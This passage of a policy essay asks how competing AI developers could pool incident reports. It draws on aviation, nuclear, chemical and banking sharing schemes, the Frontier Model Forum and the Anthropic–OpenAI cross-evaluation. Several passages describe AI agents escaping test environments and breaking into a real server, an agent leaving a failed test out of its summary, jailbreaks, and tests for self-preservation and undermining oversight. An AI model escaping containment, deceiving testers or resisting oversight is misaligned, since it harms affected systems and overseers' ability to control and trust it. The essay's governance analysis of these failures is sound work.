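| Share that staff noticed and recorded | 90% | 30% |
| Escapes reported | 36 | 6 |
| Reported escapes per million agent-hours | 3.6 | 3 |
| Actual escapes per million agent-hours | 4 | 10 |

By raw count, A looks six times as dangerous as B. Dividing by agent-hours removes most of the gap, but A still looks slightly worse, even though its agents escape less than half as often. The comparison would be misleading even if B were honest, because B can't report what its staff never noticed. A's lawyers could therefore reasonably advise it to keep worse records. Automated monitoring does not solve the problem by itself. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

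A consortium therefore needs to know how well each member detects escapes. An outside evaluator could stage 20 harmless escapes at each developer without warning the staff. If A's staff record 18 and B's record 6, their detection rates are about 90% and 30%. Dividing the 36 real escapes A reported by 0.9 gives 40, and dividing B's 6 by 0.3 gives 20, which are the true figures. The estimate would be less accurate in practice, since 20 is a small sample and staged escapes may be easier or harder to notice than real ones. But this method would reward careful monitoring instead of penalising it.

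Exposure, or the amount of use, also needs to be recorded in some detail, because an hour spent attacking a mock network is much riskier than an hour spent summarising documents. The OECD's framework doesn't record exposure. Its nearest field is an optional one for how widely people use a system, from a small pilot to use across several sectors or countries. Only seven of the framework's 29 fields are mandatory, and even the date and the model's name are optional. Perset and colleagues kept the mandatory part short to make reporting simple, and they expect some users of the framework to make more fields compulsory. A consortium of developers would need to make more fields compulsory and add one for agent-hours.

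### Which norms have to come first

Much of what a developer does internally can differ from its rivals' practice without spoiling the data.

| Internal norm | When developers need to have it in common | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Record formats, and definitions of an escape or an attempt | Before they compare or add up figures | Otherwise the totals mix different things |
| Keeping logs for a minimum period | Before they compare or add up figures | Nobody can recover a deleted log |
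| Thresholds for stopping a test | Later, if at all | Pooled records can show which early signs led to harm |
| Good practice in testing and monitoring | Later | Developers can copy what worked elsewhere |
| Mission | Never | It doesn't change what a record means |
| Release policy | Never, though rivals need to know it | It affects exposure, but each company's records can show this |

Logs are perhaps the most important of these, because they make early mistakes in the definitions easier to correct. In the invented case, staff found the two near misses only because the older logs still existed. If members later broaden their definition of an escape, a developer that deletes its logs after 30 days can't go back and search the older ones. But logs may contain users' private data, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* warns that attackers can sometimes identify people even after a company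 has removed their names. Logs from internal tests carry less of this risk, so it makes sense to start with those.

Developers can pool data before they agree on when to halt testing. Suppose developer A halts all testing after any escape, while developer B halts only when an agent reaches someone else's computer. If both record every escape in the same way, a few years of data might show that the minor escapes B didn't halt for often came before serious ones, and B would have a reason to adopt A's rule. If the minor escapes never led to serious ones, A might relax its own rule. Requiring a common rule at the outset would prevent this comparison. Gekker and colleagues similarly warn that standardising terms too early can suppress useful differences in approach, and they prefer extending existing cybersecurity formats to inventing new ones.

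Formats and thresholds don't always develop in this order. The Frontier Model Forum published preliminary reporting tiers for biology evaluations ten days before it announced its members' information-sharing agreement in March 2025, though both presumably took months to prepare.

A developer may still refuse to help a rival whose release policy it considers reckless. That would show a lack of goodwill, but the two companies' figures would be just as comparable.

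### Whether a definition can avoid values

Someone who thinks shared values must come first could object that this sorting already depends on them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* accepts that defining an AI incident involves questions of "semantics, values, and law". The OECD's definition includes violations of human rights and harm to communities, and companies could disagree about both. Evaluations involve similar choices. In part of the joint government test, an agent failed if it refused a harmless task, even when refusing also kept it from following a malicious instruction hidden in a file. A company that cares most about preventing harm might have counted that refusal as a pass.

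A definition of an incident works better if it describes something an outsider could observe, such as an agent connecting to a computer outside the test environment without a person's approval. If an incident were defined as a breach of the limits a company has set, the company with the strictest limits would have the most incidents. Developers can agree that an observable event happened and record it while disagreeing about how bad it was. If each record contains enough detail, every company can apply its own standard to the whole pool. Similarly, under the OECD's framework, countries report incidents in a common form but decide for themselves how to respond.

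This reply works well for escapes, stolen models and successful attacks on safeguards. It is weaker for deception and manipulation, because someone has to interpret what the model was doing before they can record an incident. If an agent leaves a failed test out of its summary, one developer may log an attempt to deceive and another a careless mistake. Developers could share the transcript and each judge it for themselves, but staff will save it only if they think the omission might matter. To that extent, Deutsch's condition of compatible values still applies.

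## What shared reporting achieved in other industries

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told their company, but there was no mechanism for passing the information to other airlines (NASA, 2021). Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

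Airlines, nuclear plants, chemical companies and banks have since used shared reporting schemes to learn from each other's failures. They resemble AI developers more than states do, but the effects of their schemes are hard to measure. None of the schemes was set up as an experiment, and in some of them nearly every company joined at once, which left no outsiders for comparison.

### Aviation and the neutral host

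The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots and can suspend them, started a voluntary reporting programme in May 1975. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme, so it asked NASA to run it as a third party. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. NASA knew a great deal about flying, did not compete with airlines and could not punish pilots.

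NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the staff handle a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker sends in an account of what happened. A strip at the top of the form holds the person's name and address.
2. Two analysts, who have themselves worked in aviation, read it within five working days. If it describes a continuing hazard, they can send an alert without names to whoever is able to fix the problem.
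3. The analysts combine reports of the same event and choose some for full analysis. They may phone the sender to ask for details.
4. They remove everything that could identify the sender and return the strip as proof that the report arrived.
5. The finished record goes into a public database, and the staff destroy the original.

Analysts can ask follow-up questions while they still know who sent the report, but the name will no longer be on record if an investigator asks for it a year later. NASA says the system has never revealed a reporter's identity.

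The FAA also gives limited immunity to people who report. It may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's certificate if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot sent the report within 10 days, and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover accidents, crimes or events that suggest incompetence. Under a similar rule for AI, the engineer who left the network setting wrong in the invented case could safely report the two near misses. The break-in might fall outside the waiver, since it reached a real company and may have been a crime.

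Immunity is valuable to pilots because the FAA could otherwise stop them from working. Few AI incidents expose anyone to a comparable regulatory penalty, so immunity would be a weaker incentive to report them.

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, for a total of 2,068,784 by the end of that year. The monthly number grew partly because people report more readily than they used to. It also depends on how much they fly, and it fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet. The totals are a poor measure of risk, but they show that people will send embarrassing accounts to a host they trust.

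NASA has issued 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. In 2023, for example, an alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport led the airport to enlarge and move a painted cross so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway. NASA cannot order such changes, and it lacks the staff to study every report. Some years ago Linda Connell, then director of the reporting program, told InvestigateWest that only 20% of reports got full processing and that funding had been flat since 1997.

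American airlines have become far safer since the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976, but it is hard to tell how much ASRS contributed. Over the same decades, airlines also installed alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, adopted better simulators and trained junior pilots to challenge a captain's mistakes.

### Pooled flight data

Pilots can only report what they notice, but airliners also record speed, height, engine settings and much else throughout a flight, and airlines study these recordings for signs of trouble. A 2001 FAA rule protects airlines and pilots in approved programmes from punishment based on the recordings, except for crimes and deliberate acts. Agreements with pilots' unions commonly let only a union representative identify the crew of a recorded flight.

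In 2007 the FAA and a small group of airlines began combining such data in a system called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government, analyses the data. Each airline can compare itself with the whole industry but cannot see a rival's figures. More than 40 airlines had joined within about ten years.

Suppose that 40 airlines each have two dangerously steep descents a year at the same airport. Each airline might blame its own crews, but if the airlines pool their reports, they will see 80 such descents a year, which suggests that something is wrong with the approach.

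Pooling of flight data began three decades after pooling of pilots' reports. In between, *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* describes, individual airlines set up internal reporting programmes under agreements with the FAA and their pilots' unions. This sequence fits the view that sharing sensitive data requires trust first, although pooling flight data also required better recorders and computers. The trust that mattered was mostly between airlines, unions and the FAA. Airlines didn't have to trust each other with their raw data because MITRE acted as an intermediary.

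The effect of pooled flight data on safety is also uncertain. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of government and industry, estimates that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Pooling can explain little of this drop because it began only near the end of that period.

### Nuclear power and pressure from peers

After a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in March 1979, a presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards. The electric utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Three decades later, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, drawing heavily on political scientist Joseph Rees's work.

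In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees gives the fullest account of how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) changed the industry. The title refers to the risk that a serious accident at the worst-run plant could ruin every utility. INPO keeps its assessments secret, so Rees worked largely from papers in the files of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility subject to freedom-of-information law. He found that before the Three Mile Island accident each utility had behaved like "an island unto itself". The industry therefore had no common norms of its own when INPO began, and INPO spent years creating them. It did not publish its *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* until more than two decades after its founding.

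INPO's main tool is peer inspection. When the oil spill commission reported in 2011, there were 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO sent about 20 inspectors to each site every two years. About a third were permanent staff, another third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, watching people work and checking equipment. INPO then posted any useful lessons on a private website without naming the plant.

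Once a year, INPO's president meets privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and tells them every plant's grade, from 1 for the best to 5 for the worst. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain why on the spot. A 5 triggers a shutdown, though no plant had received one since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. One executive said the system gets "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer".

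Utilities face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. They own a mutual insurance company, which sees the grades and charges well-run plants less. It also requires its members to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight. No utility had tried to show equivalent oversight instead of joining, and the insurer's board would probably have discussed cancelling the coverage of any that did.

INPO has the backing of a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. INPO tells the NRC about serious problems that a utility fails to correct. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began reporting pervasive safety problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where they found that employees had been sleeping on the job. More inspections, meetings and letters followed, but the utility's response did not satisfy INPO. The NRC ordered the plant to shut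 down in 1987. In January 1988, INPO wrote confidentially to a committee of the utility's board about serious problems at the plant and in the corporate organisation above it (Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, 1988). A panel of industry experts convened by INPO also condemned the utility's plan for reopening the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs.

People in the industry took Peach Bottom as proof of INPO's power. It also shows the limits, since more than two years of peer pressure did not fix the plant before the regulator closed it. INPO has sometimes succeeded earlier. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that INPO, in its first 15 years, persuaded some companies to shut plants down or delay starting them until they had dealt with specific safety problems.

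The oil spill commission credits the nuclear industry with far fewer emergency shutdowns and with cutting the rate of collective radiation accidents to a sixth of its 1980s level. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) probably contributed, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was tightening its own oversight at the same time. Every nuclear utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with. Peer inspection also misses problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. INPO had inspected the plant, and the NRC had recently placed it in its best category.

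The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial. A review that the utilities commissioned in 1985 recommended publicly naming the best and worst plants. The utilities rejected the idea, preferring to be frank with each other in private.

### Chemicals and a code without penalties

In the chemical industry, too, an accident at one company damaged all of them. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to join.

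Responsible Care was mainly a code of conduct, though its members also met often to exchange good practice. Its six codes set out more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, accidents and workers' health. Each company chose its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company, but it had not expelled any for breaking the codes by the time researchers first tested the results.

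The programme is a good test of whether common norms are enough, because members accepted the same written norms from the start. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with other chemical companies. American law requires plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals whether or not their owners belong to a trade association. King and Lenox collected these reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Their sample included 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

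They first weighted chemicals more heavily if the government considers smaller spills of them an emergency, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release each year. A plant's score was the difference between its actual and expected releases, so size alone did not make a plant look bad. Finally, they averaged the scores of each company's plants and measured how much the company improved each year.

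Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. Members also improved more slowly than non-members when King and Lenox accounted for differences such as size and past pollution. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared each company with itself over time, but few companies joined or left after 1990, so this comparison had little data to draw on. King and Lenox concluded that Responsible Care had probably not sped up its members' improvement, and were more cautious about whether it had slowed it.

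Toxicity-weighted releases across the whole industry fell by nearly half in those years. Members reduced theirs no faster than they had before the programme began, while non-members sped up their reductions. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies that hadn't joined. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their pollution more carefully in 1990, which would have made them look worse at the start.

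Later researchers criticised the study but mostly reached a similar result for pollution. In a working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that companies chose whether to join the programme. If companies joined because they found pollution hard to reduce, the programme would not be the cause of their slow progress. They partly address this by looking at a company's other plants. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey may make Dow more likely to belong to the programme, but it should not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. In the published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), they found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

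The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a reduction less than a quarter as large, at 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Employers usually have to report a work-related accident only if it kills someone or sends at least three people to hospital, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

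Both findings are plausibly right. An explosion makes the news and hurts every chemical company, so members have a reason to press each other to prevent one. Few people notice a gradual rise in emissions. If AI developers respond in the same way, a consortium might reduce spectacular escapes and do much less about slow or hidden harms.

Outside checks did not obviously help. From 2005 the trade association required members to have an independent auditor certify their management systems. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure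 for reducing waste without confirming that waste has fallen. The White House accord's requirement that AI companies hire outside auditors could fail in the same way if the auditors check only paperwork.

The programme did protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that after it began, an accident at one company did less harm to the others. This benefits members but also weakens their reason to police each other. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses three dangers: bad performers join to hide among good ones, members stop trying after joining, and outsiders benefit without contributing.

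### Cybersecurity and free-riding

Attackers try the same method on one bank after another, so a bank that has just stopped an attack can help the next. After a 1998 presidential directive encouraged industries to exchange warnings, financial companies opened a sharing centre, now called FS-ISAC, in 1999. Members pay a fee, can submit reports anonymously, and mark each item with a colour that shows how widely recipients may share it. The centre can exclude a member that breaks the rules, but it is not a regulator. The banks already had some of the same regulators and faced the same attackers, and they didn't need to run their security departments the same way.

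*Sharing information on computer systems security* (2003), by the economists Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn, showed that sharing lets companies reach the same level of security for less money. It also showed that unless something rewards companies for contributing, each has a reason to rely on the others' security spending and keep its own findings to itself.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Banks A and B each want ten units of security knowledge, and each unit costs $1 million to produce. Half of what one bank learns is useful to the other. Their spending, in millions of dollars, depends on which banks share what they learn.

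| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A spends 6.7, B spends 6.7 | A spends 10, B spends 5 |
| A withholds | A spends 5, B spends 10 | A spends 10, B spends 10 |

If both share, each bank produces 6.7 units and gets another 3.3 from its rival. If B then stops sharing, A must produce all ten units. B still receives half of them and needs to produce only five more, so it saves $1.7 million by withholding. If A withholds for the same reason, each bank spends $10 million. The example leaves out lost secrets and embarrassment, which would make withholding even more tempting.

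Gordon and his colleagues also found that when companies share information, each spends less on security, so total security can rise or fall. A developer that receives good jailbreak warnings from its rivals might likewise decide it needs fewer people looking for jailbreaks. A consortium could guard against this by requiring each member to contribute a minimum amount of new testing.

Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose were more hopeful in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, sharing information and spending on security reinforce each other, and sharing is more valuable when companies sell similar products. This seems to favour exchange between AI developers, whose products are close substitutes. However, part of the benefit comes from weaker price competition, which antitrust officials would not welcome. The model also concerns knowledge about defending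 a product, whereas an AI evaluation can reveal how good the product is.

The US government tried to solve the problem by making sharing free, automatic and legally safe. Its Automated Indicator Sharing programme passes on technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious computer. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has run it since 2016, with legal protection for companies under the 2015 cyber-sharing law. The inspector general's office of the Department of Homeland Security has audited it repeatedly:

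- DHS OIG (2020) found that more participants had joined but urged CISA to get them to contribute more, which suggests that many were mainly receiving.
- DHS OIG (2022) found that the number of participants from outside the federal government grew by 13% in 2019 and 2020, while the quality of the information hardly improved.
- In 2024, according to The Record, the auditors reported that participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the volume of indicators had dropped by 93%.
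- DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) found that the agency had met the law's requirements but had no final plan for the exchange once the law expired.

The Washington Times (2024) explains that the 93% drop happened because one important federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns about the transfer. That makes the drop less damning, but it also shows that the exchange depended on a single contributor for most of its content. Legal protection made companies less reluctant to share information but gave them no incentive to share it. The auditors also blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep contributors.

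The banks' own centre is harder to judge because no public record of members' losses allows a comparison with non-members. Its survival since 1999 shows that competitors can keep exchanging attack data for decades, but not how much each of them holds back.

### The cases side by side

| Scheme | Common norms beforehand | Who receives the data | Protection for those who report | Who can punish | What followed |
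|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Extensive, through FAA licences and rules | NASA, then the public without names | Anonymity and a limited waiver of penalties | The FAA, but not on the basis of reports | Over 2 million reports; effect on accidents unknown |
| Pooled flight data | Extensive, plus airlines' own reporting programmes | MITRE | No use for enforcement, with exceptions; rivals see only combined figures | The FAA, for crimes and deliberate acts | Over 40 airlines joined; effect on accidents unknown |
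| INPO | Few beyond the regulator's rules | INPO; chief executives see the grades | Secrecy from the public | Peers, the insurer and the NRC | Large safety gains, partly due to the regulator |
| Responsible Care | A written code for all members | The trade association | Companies assessed themselves | The association, which rarely if ever did | No faster cuts in pollution; probably fewer accidents |
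| FS-ISAC | Financial regulation and a common enemy | Other members | Optional anonymity and limits on passing items on | The centre, by exclusion | Has lasted since 1999; effect on losses unknown |
| Automated Indicator Sharing | Mainly a technical format | CISA, then participants | Legal protection under the 2015 law | Nobody, for failing to contribute | Participation fell by more than half in two years |

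The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the clearest evidence against the claim that companies need common internal norms before they can share failures. Its members had run their plants in their own ways. They learned a common approach through INPO's inspections, and trust among them followed. But even before INPO was founded, the utilities answered to one regulator, and the accident at Three Mile Island had frightened them all.

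Responsible Care counts against the claim that common norms are enough. Someone who thinks trust has to come first could reply that signing a code is different from believing in it, and that the chemical companies did no more than sign. This objection is reasonable, and it would also apply to any safety standard that AI developers sign under pressure from the White House or their largest competitor.

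King and Lenox compare the chemical programme with INPO and attribute the difference largely to the threat of government regulation, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They also note that there were fewer nuclear utilities and that regulation limited competition between them. Antitrust rules had made it difficult for the chemical association to penalise its members. The nuclear industry's insurance arrangement suggests a way to penalise careless companies without having their competitors impose the penalty, since an insurer can charge them more because they are riskier to insure, which has nothing to do with restricting output.

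The cases support outside authority with some reservations. Although the FAA had authority, pilots would not send in reports until it had another organization receive them. Outside certification of chemical companies achieved little. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American regimes that make companies meet security standards, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They conclude that such a regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. For AI security, they rate government-enforced standards as the most protective and voluntary collaboration as the least, though they expect enforced standards to impose the heaviest burden. These ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements.

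None of these schemes gives much reason to think that rivals should share little, but they are not a hard test of that view because the companies mostly shared things they did not compete over.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Airlines buy aircraft from the same few manufacturers and compete on fares, routes and service. Nuclear utilities mostly served separate territories when INPO began. A bank gains few customers by learning how a rival blocked a fraudulent email. AI developers, by contrast, compete over what their models can do, and many of their safety tests measure those capabilities. INPO's practice of borrowing staff from other members for inspections would be very hard to copy, because an inspector from a rival would see how a developer trains its models.

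Oil companies had a milder version of this problem. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, the commission that investigated it wanted them to create their own version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but a senior regulator warned that inspections might reveal proprietary information. ExxonMobil's chief executive added that his industry used many technologies in changing locations, whereas the nuclear industry had fixed sites and few designs. The commission insisted that the new body stay separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's lobby group, but in 2011 the industry set one up inside the API.

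AI developers could hire inspectors instead of borrowing them. INPO matches industry salaries so that its staff know as much as the people they inspect. In 2010 it had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, roughly $950,000 per reactor. Leading AI researchers earn far more than nuclear engineers, but even several times that budget would be a small expense for companies that spend billions on computing. Finding enough experts who don't already work for a developer would be harder than paying them.

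The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 106,087 reports in 2023, so a report without names could have come from almost anyone. In a consortium of six AI developers, members could more easily work out which company a report came from. The consortium may therefore have to work more like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose members know which plants are performing poorly but keep that information within the group.

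The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) protects the pilot or mechanic who reports, rather than the airline. Individuals at an AI developer would be easier to keep anonymous than the company, because a developer may have hundreds of engineers who could have seen the same event. A neutral host could accept reports directly from engineers, including about problems that executives would prefer to keep quiet. But employers would need to release the engineers from confidentiality agreements, and the host would have to remove trade secrets as well as names.

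Slow methods are of limited use in AI because the technology changes quickly. INPO inspects a site every two years, and NASA has been studying turbulence behind large aircraft since 2007. Developers would replace every model in a similar study of AI agents before it ended, though lessons about sealing a test environment should last longer than lessons about one model's behavior. NASA's quick alerts are therefore a better pattern for AI than its long studies.

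Experts in aviation and nuclear power also had decades of accidents to learn from and largely agreed on what a dangerous event looked like. AI developers are still finding new kinds of failure, and some, such as a model deceiving its testers, may show no obvious malfunction. ASRS partly avoids this difficulty by letting people describe an event in their own words and having analysts classify it later, and an AI exchange could do the same.

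There is also less public evidence about AI failures. A crash is hard to conceal, and King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law made every large chemical plant publish its toxic releases. If AI developers formed a consortium now, nobody could test it the same way, because neither members nor non-members publish comparable figures on escapes or near misses. To find out whether the consortium worked, a government would have to start collecting those figures from both groups before the consortium formed.

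## What AI developers have shared so far

In 2020 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose founders included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, launched the AI Incident Database, the earliest large effort to pool reports of AI failures. The public database was meant to stop engineers from repeating old mistakes, and contributors were not asked for confidential information. Within a few years it held more than 2,000 reports of harm. Most drew on news coverage, and few came from the records of the companies that had built the systems.

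Companies had little reason to contribute, because the database publishes its entries and usually names the companies involved. Contributors get no protection from lawsuits, and developers can read every entry without contributing any. People also disagreed about what to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. Even so, an agreed definition would probably not have persuaded the developer in the invented case to publish its two near misses.

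### The Frontier Model Forum

AI developers began sharing information privately soon after the government pushed them to. On July 21, 2023, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, including one to set up or join a forum for sharing information about risks. Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta, which had also made the commitments, joined the following year. The founders' aims were modest at first. In *Our purpose*, they described the Forum as "one vehicle for cross-organizational discussions" about safety.

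The members took another 20 months to sign an agreement. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, they spent about a year of that time working with their experts and lawyers to decide what companies could share and to set up legal protections. Meanwhile, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other members. These briefings were easier and exposed the senders to very little risk, because the information was public or about to be. They were much like the confidence-building measures that rival states use.

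The agreement of March 2025 covers three kinds of information. The last column applies them to the invented case.

| Category | The Forum's examples | What might qualify in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data, other attempts to get round safeguards | The faulty network setting, if members count a gap in a test environment |
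| Threats | Likely attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack | Nothing, because no outsider attacked the developer |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with biological or nuclear weapons, hacking, a model's ability to act on its own | The agent's success in breaking into a real server |

The agreement has no separate categories for incidents, near misses or root-cause findings. A member could describe an escape as a capability of concern, but the published terms don't clearly require the member to tell the others that the escape happened, or why. Sharing is also voluntary.

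The members also restricted what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, designing safety evaluations, planning for incidents and finding flaws in a company's own systems. Another is using the information in training, for instance to generate artificial examples that correct a known safety gap. This use is probably the hardest to police, because training that makes a model safer can also make it more useful to customers. The brief mentions no audit or penalty for misuse, though the agreement itself may contain one.

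In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that its members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used their information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or dangerous purposes. Three months later, the Forum called the first year's results "promising" and wrote that shared information had led to concrete improvements across member firms.

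Outsiders can't tell from the Forum's statements whether its members have shared information a handful of times or several hundred. The Forum has published no count of the items shared, no breakdown of who gave and who received them, and no example of a flaw that one company fixed because another warned it. NASA publishes the monthly number of reports from pilots without identifying any of them, so the Forum could presumably publish a total without breaching any member's confidentiality.

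The Forum is also less independent than NASA. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, its operating board consists of representatives of the member companies. This may have helped the members agree, since each had a say in the rules. But it also means that anyone who would have to press a silent member for more reports works for that member or one of its competitors.

The outside study *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scores 16 companies against the 2023 commitments on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Four of the indicators cover whether a company shares information with other companies, whether it shares information with governments, whether it has a forum for doing so, and whether that forum passes on information about risks.

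The average overall score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, Apple came last with 13%, and the Forum's six members took the top six places, each with at least 60%. These figures imply that the members averaged at least 16 points more than the other ten companies. Membership could directly earn a company only two of the 30 indicators, or about 7 points, which is not enough to explain the whole gap. But the companies that joined may already have had larger safety teams and published more. The scores are also a poor measure of private sharing, because companies would get no credit for sharing in secret, and the evidence ends three months before the members signed their agreement.

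Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that all six members were party to the agreement. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he argues that building on trusted relationships will be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. The Forum's history only partly supports this, because those relationships developed around a new institution. Before the companies exchanged anything under formal rules, they had a government commitment to honour and had completed a year of legal work. They did not have a common safety framework, and the agreement did not require one.

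### Two rivals test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their own safety tests on each other's models. They published the results simultaneously on August 27. According to The AI Track's *OpenAI and Anthropic Cross-Evaluate AI Models for Safety, Alignment, and Misuse Resistance*, each company gave the other special access to its models and relaxed some external safeguards so that testers could see more of the models' own behavior.

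Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's half of the work in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They looked for sycophancy, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help people do harm, and the ability to undermine safety tests and human oversight. They also tested whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative. OpenAI's tests covered other topics, including jailbreaks, invented facts and scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims.

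| | Anthropic tested OpenAI's models | OpenAI tested Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| More favourable result | o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as Anthropic's own models, or better | The Claude models resisted many jailbreaks |
| Less favourable result | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed some worrying behaviour, mainly in helping with misuse | The Claude models often declined to answer factual questions |

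Anthropic assessed its competitor's o3 and o4-mini models favorably, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* also reports. OpenAI's main result was more mixed. On questions designed to tempt a model into making things up, the Claude models refused to answer as often as 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less but gave more wrong answers. Which result is better depends on whether a customer would prefer a mistake or no answer, and the two companies could publish without settling that. VentureBeat adds that both companies found reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, harder to jailbreak than general chat models.

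Anthropic and OpenAI needed very little common ground for the exercise. Each used its own tests and its own definition of bad behaviour, so the two sets of results can't be combined, but each company learned what its rival's testers could find that its own had missed. The companies also didn't need general goodwill, since they could evidently separate safety work from a commercial dispute. A few weeks before publication, Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking its terms of service and cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to its models, but said that access for safety evaluations would continue.

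Neither company had exposed much, however. Both companies' models were already on sale, and any customer could have tested them, though without the special access. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had also launched a newer model, GPT-5, which OpenAI (2025) described as substantially better on sycophancy and hallucination. Each company also had access to the other's models, so an unfair report would have invited one in return. This is the kind of reciprocity Keohane had in mind, and with only two companies, both would have known who had broken the bargain.

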